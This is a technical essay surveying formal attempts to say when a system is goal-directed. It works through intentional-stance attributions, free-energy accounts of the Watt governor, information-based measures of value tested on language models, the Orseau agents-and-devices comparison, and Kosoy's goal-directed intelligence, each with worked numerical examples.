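*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's two premises but proposes a different restriction, on which a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility. "Best" could mean the quickest for a particular observer. Someone facing a chess program can predict its moves more quickly by asking what would win than by working through its code by hand. "Best" could also mean the shortest computer program that predicts the behaviour.

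The twitching robot fails the second version. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is very short. A program that models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and picks the one with utility 1 is much longer and predicts nothing more. The behaviour-copying reward in the two-room world fails for the same reason, because we need the whole policy to write the reward down.

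In a comment on the post, Shah objected that the proposal proves too much. Many people without technical training have no better way to predict a laptop than to treat it as pursuing a goal, but that gives them no reason to fear it will take over the world. The laptop is a good counterexample to the version that depends on the observer, but not to the version based on the shortest program. Another commenter made a practical objection to both versions. To find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximiser, we have to work out how it would behave, and once we know that, we can answer directly whether it would deceive us.

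This restriction excludes systems with complicated goals and a simple mechanism. It requires a programming language and a way to compare whole explanations, which include beliefs and methods of choosing as well as goals. That comparison is difficult because, as a theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann shows, simplicity alone can't separate a system's goals from its method of choosing. Vanessa Kosoy has nevertheless proposed a measure of goal-directedness based on description length.

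### Which goals and beliefs a process can have

So far we have varied the goal and the beliefs separately. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, treat them together in a mathematical framework inspired by Dennett. They assume that an observer knows how a system would respond, perhaps at random, to every sequence of inputs. The observer then imagines an environment that takes in the system's actions and sends back inputs, along with a success signal that the system can't see. This environment, which needn't resemble the real one, represents both what the system believes and what it wants. The observer may attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system if its behaviour maximises the probability that success occurs at least once in the imagined environment.

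Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because in an environment where success is impossible, all behaviour is equally good, as it is under the zero reward. McGregor and colleagues therefore also ask when a system's behaviour is the *only* optimal one. They prove that this is possible for all deterministic systems and no others. For any deterministic system, there is an environment in which the first departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. A system that acts at random can't be uniquely optimal, because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would do just as well.

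Unique optimality therefore distinguishes a trained game player from the random chooser, but not from the stone. McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the hope that we could recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

Requiring beliefs to change rationally as evidence comes in doesn't exclude silly attributions either, because if an attribution is permissible now, an updated version of it is always permissible at the next step. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, except that it also assumes that success hasn't happened yet. Suppose the system either succeeds at the first step and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y. It can't tell which it is in, but X has a probability of 90 per cent. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring its first. The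 system should choose B, because in X it has already achieved its goal.

Limits on memory change these results. In the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver has to turn off at the second of two identical junctions but can't remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns, she leaves at the first junction, and if she never turns, she misses both. If she tosses a coin at each junction, she succeeds a quarter of the time, and no other fixed probability of turning does as well. McGregor and colleagues analyse a version of this puzzle and find that no attribution to the optimal driver updates in the way just described. The puzzle also complicates our expected verdict on the random chooser, since tossing a coin is sometimes the best way for a forgetful agent to pursue a goal.

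McGregor and colleagues regard permitting many attributions as a strength, because for Dennett, treating something as an agent is a choice. But they acknowledge that their framework cannot rank the attributions. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that the agent believes it will fail unless it does exactly what it does, and they suspect that a better account of limited agents will help to exclude such explanations.

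### The Watt governor and free energy

Some theories replace reward with a quantity that the system minimises. In active inference, perception and action both reduce variational free energy, which measures how badly a model fits the system's inputs. Under simplifying assumptions, free energy becomes a weighted prediction error. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) gives an active inference account of the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed.

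*Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes how the governor works. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls attached. When the wheel speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve, which slows the wheel down. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor a standard example of a system that works without representing anything. A computer doing the same job would first measure the speed, but the governor has no symbol for it.

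A simplified calculation shows why a free-energy description fits so easily. Suppose the wheel settles at 60 revolutions per minute, and let the prediction error be half the squared difference from 60. When the governor closes the valve and the wheel slows from 66 revolutions per minute to 62, the error falls from 18 to 2. We chose 60 because that is where the wheel settles. We can do the same for a marble in a bowl by predicting that it will be at the bottom. If we predict that a stone will stay where it is, the error is zero from the start. In each case we take the prediction from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, as we did with the behaviour-copying reward.

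*Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a forum post, makes a similar complaint about thermostats. A thermostat is easier to think of as a feedback control system, although one can also say that it "predicts" a constant temperature and that the heater makes the prediction come true.

A defender can accept all this and distinguish two kinds of system. According to *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), the governor *is* a model of its surroundings from an outside observer's point of view, whereas a brain may *have* a model that it uses to make inferences. The paper also suggests that we may say a system has a model if doing so leads to testable predictions we wouldn't otherwise have made. The governor's balls, linkage and valve already explain how it responds to a heavier load, so anyone who says it has a model would have to find a response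 that these parts don't explain.

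## Testing information measures that link actions to world states

A robot that wants to be in room 1 should act differently depending on whether the "switch" action works, whereas a stone does the same thing either way. Mutual information measures this kind of dependence, so we could say that a system values something if its behaviour carries enough information about its world. Unlike the behaviour-copying reward, which fits every system, this definition excludes the stone, whose behaviour carries no such information.

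### How much an optimal policy reveals about its world

According to a theorem by Harwood and colleagues, an observer who learns which policy is best gains n log₂ m bits of information about a world with n states and m actions. The observer already knows the reward but not the transition probabilities (the chances that each action in each state leads to each next state). Beforehand, the observer treats all possible sets of these probabilities as equally likely.

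In the two-room world, the observer starts with four unknown probabilities: the chance that each of the two actions leads to room 1 from each of the two rooms. If room 1 gives more reward, the best policy in either room is to take the action more likely to lead there. In each room, the two actions are initially equally likely to be the better one, so learning the best policy for both rooms gives the observer 2 bits of information. The observer still doesn't know the exact probabilities. If "stay" turns out to be best in room 1, the expected chance that it leads to room 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but every value between 0 and 1 remains possible.

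The general proof works by swapping the effects of actions. A world with three states and two actions, a and b, has eight policies. Policy A takes action a in every state. Policy B takes action b in state 2 and action a elsewhere. If policy A is best in some world, swapping the effects of the two actions in state 2 gives a new world where policy B moves between states exactly as policy A did in the old one. Policy B therefore earns the same reward and is the best policy in the new world. The swap matches worlds one to one and preserves volume in the space of possible worlds, so the two policies are best in equally large sets of worlds. The same argument works for any pair of policies.

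Ties between policies could invalidate this, but Harwood and colleagues prove that worlds with ties make up a negligible share of the total. The difference between two policies' returns is a smooth function of a kind that equals zero either everywhere or almost nowhere, and for any two policies they construct a world where it isn't zero. Each of the eight policies is therefore the single best policy in an eighth of all possible worlds, and learning which one is best conveys log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With mⁿ policies, the same reasoning gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

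The result holds for discounted rewards, for average rewards and, with a minor condition, for rewards over a fixed number of steps. The observer's starting beliefs can be non-uniform, as long as relabelling the actions would leave them unchanged. But the reward must depend only on the state, and the policy must be deterministic, have no memory and have access to the full state.

### High scores without a goal

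Harwood and colleagues don't claim the converse, that any system whose behaviour carries n log₂ m bits must be a reward maximiser. The converse is false, but a definition of valuing would need something like it.

A reward minimiser scores the same as a maximiser. If we replace every reward r with 1 − r, the system that minimised the old reward maximises the new one, so by the theorem it also scores 3 bits. This isn't overgeneration, because a minimiser does value something, but we can't use the score to determine which outcome a system is pursuing.

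The score also admits rules that pursue no single outcome. For example, a system might pick the action more likely to take it from state 1 to state 3, from state 2 to state 2, and from state 3 to state 1. Each choice is equally likely to be a or b, and the three choices are independent, so this rule also carries 3 bits. A similar rule in the two-room world, taking whichever action is more likely to lead out of the current room, carries the full 2 bits, although it is not the best policy for any pair of unequal room rewards.

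A system can even score the maximum without trying to reach any state. Suppose it looks up each action's chance of leading to state 1, deletes the first two digits after the decimal point, and takes the action with the larger remainder. Chances of 0.312 and 0.258 become remainders of 2 and 8, so it takes the second action, which is less likely to lead to state 1. The two actions are equally likely to have the larger remainder, so this rule also carries 3 bits.

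A higher threshold wouldn't exclude these rules. Harwood and colleagues prove that no rule for assigning policies to worlds can carry more information than the logarithm of the number of policies, which is 3 bits here. The reward maximiser and its imitators already reach this limit.

| System in a world with three states and two actions | Information about the world |
|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | 3 bits |
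| Reward minimiser | 3 bits |
| Rule with a different target in each state | 3 bits |
| Larger-remainder rule | 3 bits |
| Wire that passes on a reward maximiser's choices | 3 bits |
| Stone or fixed response | 0 bits |
| Random chooser | 0 bits |
| Lookup table filled in by coin tosses | 0 bits |

The zeros match what we expected, because these systems would behave the same way in any world. But a zero doesn't prove that a system values nothing. A dancer who wants only to perform a fixed series of steps would attempt the same steps in every world, so she would also score zero. The theorem doesn't cover goals like hers, which are about actions.

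The score also describes how policies vary across worlds, so a single policy has no score of its own. Suppose a stone counts as always choosing "stay", which is the best policy for reaching room 1 in a quarter of all possible two-room worlds. If someone tells us that "stay" is the best policy in our world, we learn 2 bits about which world we are in, but we learn them from that person, not from the stone. To score a trained AI system, we would have to find out how its policy would have differed in other worlds, for example by training copies of it there.

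### Value as a logarithm of resources

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, uses information to define value itself. Qian sets aside morality, price and psychology, and defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce resource, such as money, energy or computing time, into progress towards its goal. The agent divides the resource among several uses. If eᵢ is the amount it spends on use i, and kᵢ is how much that use contributes to the goal, the value is

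V = Σ kᵢ ln eᵢ.

Qian derives this formula from three assumptions. Each extra unit spent on a use adds less value than the one before. The values of separate uses add up. Changing the unit of measurement, such as from hours to minutes, changes the total only by a constant that doesn't depend on how the agent divides the resource. The last assumption requires a logarithm, which turns multiplying by 60 into adding a constant.

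An agent gets the most value by dividing its resource in proportion to the weights. For example, suppose it has 10 hours for two uses with weights of 1 and 4. If it spends 2 hours on the first and 8 on the second, the value is ln 2 + 4 ln 8 = 9.01. If it spends 5 hours on each, the value is 5 ln 5 = 8.05.

A river can meet the same standard, though Qian doesn't consider this case. Suppose a river sends 20 per cent of its water down one channel and 80 per cent down another. If we set the goal weights at 0.2 and 0.8 and count 100 units of water, the river's split has a value of 4.10, the highest possible. An even split would have a value of 3.91. By this formula the river is a perfect maximiser, but we took the weights from its behaviour, just as we took the behaviour-copying reward from the policy. We could do the same for any other split.

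The test becomes harder to pass if we observe the system with different amounts of the resource. The formula implies that the shares stay the same when the total changes, so a river that shifts to 30:70 in a flood doesn't fit a single set of weights. But a concrete divider that keeps the split at 20:80 at every water level does fit, even though it doesn't value anything either.

The formula also leaves out some genuine goals. Qian acknowledges that it doesn't cover all-or-nothing goals, goals that an agent can fully satisfy, or a preference for risk. Someone who will be evicted unless she pays $500 in rent may get no benefit from the first $250, but the formula makes the first dollars the most valuable.

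### Information as a limit on growth

Qian connects value to information through a repeated bet. In each round, an agent divides its budget among the possible states of the world, and only the part it placed on the actual state pays out. The payout becomes the budget for the next round. If X is the state and Y is a signal that the agent sees before it bets, the signal can raise the growth rate of the budget's logarithm by no more than the mutual information between them:

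ΔG ≤ I(X; Y).

The agent reaches this limit by betting on each outcome in proportion to its probability given the signal. Qian credits the core of the result to John Kelly's 1956 work on gambling, and the version with signals to Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover.

Suppose a parcel is equally likely to arrive in either of two rooms, a winning bet pays double, and a sensor identifies the right room three quarters of the time. The sensor carries 0.13 nats of information, which is also the limit on the agent's average logarithmic growth per bet. An agent that bets 75 per cent of its budget on the room the sensor indicates and the rest on the other room multiplies its budget by 1.5 when the sensor is right and by 0.5 when it is wrong. Its average growth is 0.75 ln 1.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5 = 0.13, which equals the limit. If it bets 99 per cent on the indicated room and 1 per cent on the other, its average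 growth is −0.47, and it will eventually lose almost everything.

Qian writes growth as a potential gain minus a loss:

G = D(q‖r) − D(q‖p).

Here q stands for the true probabilities, r for those implied by the payouts and p for those the agent uses, and D measures how far its second argument is from its first. For the overconfident agent, the formula gives 0.13 − 0.60 = −0.47. The agent's mistake in this example is about the world, but Qian treats the loss as misalignment. The formula would assign no loss to an agent with perfectly accurate beliefs, even if that agent spent its winnings on something terrible.

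### The tests on language models

Qian tested these ideas on language models. In the first test, four models answered 100 questions, each with one correct action out of seven. The correct actions had an entropy of 1.92 nats, which is the most information that any model's answers could carry about them. Qian used 48 of the questions to estimate how likely each action was to be correct given the model's answer, then bet on the other 52 using these estimates. The last column gives the growth when Qian bet as if each model were nearly certain to be right.

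| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | Information (nats) | Growth on new questions (nats) | Growth with overconfident bets (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 79% | 1.28 | 0.92 | −3.26 |
| 3 billion | 87% | 1.56 | 1.24 | −0.86 |
| 7 billion | 96% | 1.78 | 1.42 | 0.73 |
| 8 billion | 86% | 1.51 | 1.11 | −1.66 |

The largest model was less accurate than the 7-billion-parameter model, and its answers carried less information. Information therefore followed ability here, not size.

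Before running a larger test, Qian fixed the predictions and pass marks. Ten models from five families answered 240 questions in each of three areas: recognising what a user wants, answering multiple-choice questions, and sorting texts by topic. Across the 30 combinations of model and area, the rank correlation between information and accuracy was 0.977. Each extra nat of information was associated with 0.935 nats of extra growth on new questions.

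Qian then added mathematical reasoning, step-by-step execution of a simple program, and code writing, with six models for each. To keep the set of possible answers small, Qian reduced each answer to one of four or six classes, for example by taking the remainder after dividing a mathematical answer by 4. Over 42 combinations of model and task, the slope was 0.953. Eleven of the twelve checks passed. The exception was the link between information and accuracy in code writing, where the six models were too similar in ability to rank clearly.

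These results are less informative about value than the correlations suggest. Qian calculated both information and growth from the same kind of table, which counts how often each answer occurs with each correct action. On the questions used to build the table, the two quantities are equal by arithmetic, as Qian points out. The close match on new questions shows that a model's pattern of right and wrong answers was stable across sets of questions. The models also gave only answers, which Qian's procedure turned into bets.

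In a later experiment, the agents used the information themselves. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, and competed in a shared betting pool. The difference in growth between two agents matched the difference in their information to within 0.046 nats. Qian also designed a pair of signals that were worth nothing separately but 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, together. Combining them gave a measured advantage of 0.62 nats. This is better evidence that capable agents can turn information into gains, but the experiment's rules defined what counted as a gain.

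### A classifier with the wrong labels

Mutual information depends only on how reliably one variable indicates another, so renaming the values doesn't change it. This gives a counterexample, which Qian doesn't work through, to the idea that information measures success. Suppose the seven actions are to send a customer to one of seven departments. A perfect classifier sends everyone to the right department, and its answers carry 1.92 nats of mutual information. Now shift each answer by one, so that customers who need department 1 go to department 2, and so on, with those who need department 7 going to department 1. No customer reaches the right department, but the answers still carry 1.92 nats, because anyone who knows the pattern can work out where each customer should have gone.

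The relabelled classifier has an accuracy of zero but still scores higher than the best model in Qian's test, which was 96 per cent accurate and scored 1.78 nats. Qian's betting procedure would also give the relabelled classifier the highest possible growth, because the procedure learns from earlier questions that "department 2" means department 1. Someone who instead bet the whole budget on each answer as given would lose it all in the first round. Of the 5,040 ways to match seven answers to seven departments one to one, 1,854 never give a correct answer, and all of them score the full 1.92 nats.

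Qian's theory can handle both counterexamples. Its inequality only sets an upper limit on growth, so a system may have plenty of information without using it. Qian also states that value exists only relative to a goal, much as motion exists only relative to a frame of reference. If the goal is to send customers to the right department, we can count the relabelled classifier's mistakes. The river is a perfect maximiser only relative to weights that nobody had a reason to choose.

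This reply defends the mathematics but concedes that the theory doesn't identify which systems have goals or what those goals are. Qian accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a system's goals, and adds that an agent can correct its beliefs by observing the world, but the world contains no fact about what the agent ought to value. The user therefore has to supply the goal weights. The theory can then be used to measure how well a system uses its resources, which is useful for comparing AI systems at an agreed task. It can't show whether a system has some other goal, or whether the task is worth doing.

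### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object to measures that depend on a goal supplied from outside because, they argue, the information then has meaning for the scientist who chose the goal and not for the system. They propose counting only the information about its surroundings that a system needs to keep itself in existence. To find it, they compare how well the system persists normally with how well it persists after an intervention scrambles its relation to its surroundings.

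Swapping rocks between fields does not make them more likely to crumble within a year. Moving a hurricane to another warm sea hardly changes its condition an hour later. But birds that have stored food and remember where it is are more likely to die if we move them to another part of the forest. The birds' information about their surroundings therefore counts because it helps them survive, while any information that the rocks and hurricanes carry hardly counts.

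The method also detects information that a system uses badly. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. Suppose the food is equally likely to be in either of two places, and both normal and mutant bacteria sense its location perfectly. Both have 1 bit of information, but the normal bacterium always finds the food and the mutant never does. If we scramble that information, each finds the food half the time, which is worse for the normal bacterium but better for the mutant. The mutant resembles the relabelled classifier, except that its mistakes now count against it.

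In simulations of agents that search for food, *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) found a threshold above which extra information had little or no effect on how long an agent lived. Below the threshold, each lost bit shortened its life. A plain count of bits would therefore overstate how much of an agent's information helps it survive.

The drawback of this repair is that survival becomes the only goal. A honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder uses information about the intruder in a way that shortens its own life, so that information has negative value for the bee. If a parcel robot keeps running whether or not it delivers anything, knowing where the parcels are has no value for it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert let users replace their measure of existence with another, so someone could use the number of deliveries, but then the goal would again come from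 outside.

### Agents that succeed at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, infer more from an agent's behaviour by requiring it to succeed at many goals. They consider agents that receive a goal as input, such as "go to room 2, then press the button, then return". If an agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of such goals, an observer can recover the transition probabilities of its world from the agent's choices alone.

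The proof uses goals that offer a choice. Suppose "switch" works 75 per cent of the time in room 1, and the agent will try it there 100 times. With its first action, the agent commits to either "at most r" or "more than r" successes, and it achieves the goal if the count matches its choice. A good agent chooses "more than 60" when r is 60 and "at most 90" when r is 90. As the observer raises r, the agent's choice changes at about 75, which reveals the probability that "switch" works.

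The estimate improves as the goals get longer. If δ is the largest fraction by which the agent falls short of the best possible success rate, and n is the largest number of successive sub-goals, the error in estimating a probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.75 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.06 for a perfect agent and at most 0.09 for one that succeeds half as often.

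Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee was empty. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random, and reduces the number of goals they must achieve. For agents that choose partly at random, δ must be below one half. This limit is necessary in a world with two actions because an agent that chooses entirely at random picks the better side of each either-or goal half the time. It therefore achieves at least half the best possible success rate, even though its choices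 carry no information about the world.

An agent's choices reveal much less when its goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is perfect at such goals, its choices place no limits on any single transition probability. This is consistent with the theorem of Harwood and colleagues, which can give the full n log₂ m bits even for a single step. In the two-room example, learning that one action is more likely than another to reach room 1 conveys information, but either probability could still have any value.

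Requiring success at many goals excludes the systems that caused trouble for the other measures. A stone asked to go to room 2 stays where it is, and a reward minimiser goes to room 2 even when we ask for room 1. The river has no way to receive a request. Requiring success at only one task would exclude far fewer systems. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that we can interpret any system as having a model of its surroundings if it keeps things within a set of states that the observer has chosen as good. The paper's example is a doorstop, which qualifies because it holds a door open, although the "beliefs" we attribute to it never change.

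Success on many goals tests ability, but it is a poor definition of valuing. A route planner that can find the way to any destination could pass without preferring any of them. A chess program that only tries to win would fail, although winning is a clear example of something a program might value. An agent that went to room 2 whenever we asked for room 1, and vice versa, would also fail, even though its policy would contain the same information as that of an agent that went to the right room. We could still recover the transition probabilities by swapping the labels. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not how the agent uses it.

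### What a low score rules out

A low score can be more conclusive than a high one. Suppose a system's answers in the seven-class task carry only 0.5 nats of information. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then implies that the system can't be right more than about 59 per cent of the time, even if we choose the most favourable labels for its answers. The relabelled classifier has the highest possible score but is never right, so a high score doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy.

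For policies, a low score rules out perfect pursuit of any goal that depends only on states. If a method of choosing policies carries less than 3 bits of information about worlds with three states and two actions, it fails to find the best policy in a non-negligible share of them, whatever the reward. This holds only for the range of worlds that the theorem assumes. If the world never varies, the best policy doesn't either, so even a perfect maximiser scores zero.

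A small shortfall in information is only weak evidence that a system isn't pursuing a goal. Suppose a robot in the two-room world chooses "stay" unless "switch" improves its chance of reaching room 1 by more than 0.1. It carries 1.95 bits instead of 2 and gives up very little reward. If it requires an improvement of more than 0.5, it carries only 1.09 bits, but the robot is still plainly trying to reach room 1. Harwood and colleagues leave the question of how much information nearly optimal policies carry to future work, so their theorem doesn't give a cut-off for imperfect systems.

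A tester can therefore use a low score to show that a system isn't responding to its surroundings well enough to pursue a particular goal reliably. To show that the system does pursue the goal, the tester needs a measure defined in terms of that goal, such as the system's success rate or maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how well a named utility function predicts what the system does. Empowerment can't show this, because it doesn't depend on which states the agent prefers.

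## Requiring a goal to explain behaviour more simply than a list of responses

One way to exclude the behaviour-copying reward is to attribute a goal to a system only if the goal explains the system's behaviour more briefly, or predicts it better, than a direct description of how it responds.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this idea into a probability. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of explanation. A device explanation is a rule that maps past inputs and outputs directly to the next output. An agent explanation is a utility function plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action according to that function.

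Three of Dennett's examples illustrate the idea. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but that wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that picks strong moves by reacting to the board without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

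The observer starts by giving agents and devices a probability of one half each. Within each group, every hypothesis gets a share of the prior probability. If M_g is the average probability that the agent hypotheses assign to the recorded outputs, and M_d is the average for the device hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The averages penalise flexible groups of hypotheses. A group that could fit almost any behaviour has to spread its probability over many behaviours, so it assigns little to the one that actually occurs.

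We can try this in the two-room world. The device hypotheses give each room its own unknown probability that the robot stays, with all values equally likely beforehand. The agent hypotheses are that the robot wants room 1 or that it wants room 2, and that it errs at an unknown rate, again with all values equally likely. We watch each robot make ten choices in each room. If a robot always follows the best policy for room 1, the agent hypotheses assign its 20 choices a probability of 1/21. The device hypotheses treat the two rooms separately, so they assign 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121.

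| Robot | Probability from agent hypotheses | Probability from device hypotheses | Resulting probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for room 1 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 121 | 85% |
| Best policy for room 2 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 121 | 85% |
| Always stays | 1 in 3.9 million | 1 in 121 | 0.003% |
| Always switches | 1 in 3.9 million | 1 in 121 | 0.003% |
| Tosses a coin (five of each choice in each room) | 1 in 3.9 million | 1 in 7.7 million | 66% |

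The robot that always stays behaves like our stone, and it gets almost no credit, as we expected. But if we had watched it only in room 1, both groups of hypotheses would have fitted its behaviour equally well and the answer would have been 50 per cent.

The calculation wrongly classifies the coin tosser as an agent. The agent hypotheses have one unknown rate to fit and the device hypotheses have two, so "an agent that errs half the time" explains random behaviour more simply. The calculation also fails to show which room a successful robot wants. If a robot always does what is best for room 1, the hypothesis that it wants room 2 and errs every time fits its behaviour as well as the hypothesis that it wants room 1. A prior that favours low error rates would settle which room the robot wants and weaken the case for calling the coin tosser an agent, but the observer has to supply that prior.

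### The balloon experiments

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their device hypotheses, the triangle responds to its last move and to whatever is in the cell ahead, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. In their agent hypotheses, the triangle has one of only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

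| Movement | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changes target on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
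| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The direct route to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout route to the blue balloon gives even higher odds, because the balloon is hard to reach and few simple reactive rules would get there. A system can therefore be inefficient and still count as an agent. Random movement had a 92 per cent probability of being a device, unlike the coin tosser in our two-room version, so the result for a random system depends on the details of the hypotheses.

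The answer for the triangle that changed targets also depends on whether the agent's goal is allowed to change. The agent explanation scored 30.30 (lower is better) when the goal could change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). When Orseau and colleagues required a single goal throughout, the score rose to 92.14 and the device explanation was better.

The wall follower raises a similar doubt. Orseau and colleagues note that it might seem to want to avoid walls, but they argue that a simple reactive rule already explains its path. Their list of goals contained only balloons, however, so they never compared that rule with the goal of avoiding walls. The experiments do show that the method isn't vacuous, since its results vary with the behaviour tested.

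One way to avoid choosing the lists by hand, which Orseau and colleagues consider, is to include every computable device, giving each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its description length. But one of these devices can contain an interpreter, a program that takes a goal and works out the best action. Any agent can then be described as a device, and the description is longer only by the length of the interpreter. If we also include every computable reward, the behaviour-copying reward lets us describe any deterministic device as an agent, again with a fixed extra length. Both extra lengths depend on the programming language, and neither grows as the behaviour becomes more sophisticated.

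Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior for devices that also penalizes running time, so that a device is penalized for the interpreter's planning. Agents would still not be penalized for their planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting each bit in the agent's utility function twice. They present the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge.

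*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with having beliefs about hidden states and acting optimally on them. This check doesn't require comparing a goal with a list of responses, but it still needs a rule to exclude trivial rewards, such as one that is always zero.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, starts from the interpreter problem. Suppose we call a policy goal-directed if its description is much longer than the descriptions of its goal and beliefs combined. No ordinary computable policy can meet this definition, because "find the best policy for this goal, given these beliefs" is itself a description of the policy, and it is longer than the descriptions of the goal and beliefs by only a constant.

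Kosoy's first solution was to count computation as well as length. Her complexity measure C applies to a program that produces a circuit, which in turn computes the policy. C adds up the length of the program and the time and memory needed to produce the circuit and to run it, each multiplied by a weight. It uses the logarithms of the times, so a search through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to C as writing n bits into the program. Under this measure, finding the best policy can add far more to C than stating the goal.

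A policy π then has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are beliefs ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that earns at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

- **C(π′)** is the complexity of the rival policy.
- **C(U)** is the complexity of the utility function.
- **ζ₀** is a reference set of beliefs that gives more probability to simpler environments.
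- **D(ζ₀‖ζ)** measures how far the attributed beliefs ζ depart from that reference, in bits.
- **g** is the surplus, the number of bits by which even the cheapest equally successful policy exceeds the cost of the goal and beliefs.

For example, suppose a puzzle and the beliefs needed to solve it have a complexity of 1,000 bits, and any policy that solves it has to search 2³⁰⁰ candidates or contain the answer. The simplest successful policy then has a complexity of about 1,300 bits, and g is about 300. The behaviour-copying reward has to contain the policy, so it needs those 1,300 bits plus perhaps 20 for the instruction to compare each action with the policy's, and the surplus disappears. The surplus also disappears if we give the system contrived beliefs, such as that disaster will follow if it ever departs from its usual behaviour. Those beliefs would contain the policy too, and the D term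 would include their complexity.

A reader objected that a short wrapper program can turn any deterministic policy into a reward, by giving reward only as long as the system has done exactly what the policy would do. Every policy therefore optimises some reward with very little overhead. Any way of compressing that reward would also compress the policy, so the policy could never be much more complex than the reward. Kosoy accepted this for wrapper rewards, but replied that her definition requires the overhead to be far below zero. In the puzzle, the wrapper has an overhead of 20 bits, while the real goal has an overhead of −300 bits.

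The comparison with rivals also excludes complicated systems that achieve nothing. A lookup table filled in by coin tosses may take 10,000 bits to describe, but that length doesn't count in its favour if "always stay" does just as well at the goal we attribute to the table. The comparison excludes a stone too, because the policy of never acting takes almost no bits to describe.

The repair also excludes some agents that do have goals. The best policy in the two-room world is so short that no goal could be much shorter, so the robot has a g of about zero however reliably it goes to room 1. A person who wants to keep warm would also have a g of about zero if all she ever did was put on a coat. Kosoy's quantity depends both on having a goal and on how hard the goal is to achieve, as the word "intelligence" in its name suggests.

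### Whether a high score identifies the goal

Kosoy later found that the definition doesn't need computing time. In the unbounded version, she replaces C with plain description length and uses Solomonoff's prior, which averages over all computable hypotheses, as the reference ζ₀. No program can compute that average exactly, so there may be no program that carries out the best policy for a simple goal under this prior, even though the policy has a short definition. The interpreter argument therefore fails. A policy with an infinite g, which Kosoy calls perfectly goal-directed, must be uncomputable. Changing the programming language changes g by at most a constant. An older measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter depends much more on the language, and in some languages its top-scoring agent always takes the same action to avoid the risk of being trapped in a permanently bad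 state.

Kosoy also conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs. Formally, take any goal and beliefs of finite complexity and any small margin ε. If a policy's g is high enough under both that pair and a rival pair, then the best policy for the rival pair should come within ε of the best possible result for the original pair. A commenter pointed out that two different utility functions can share the same best policy. Kosoy answered that the aim was to produce behaviour that serves the unknown utility function, and that this doesn't require identifying it. But she came to think the formal statement is false, though another version might be true.

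Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes a successor measure. It searches for the goal that a policy serves best, and the beliefs under which it does so, with a penalty for contrived ones. She interprets the score as roughly how many of the bits needed to describe a policy contribute to its agency. She doesn't expect the search to find a stable goal for everything, writing that "there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock", but she hopes the goal becomes stable as the score rises.

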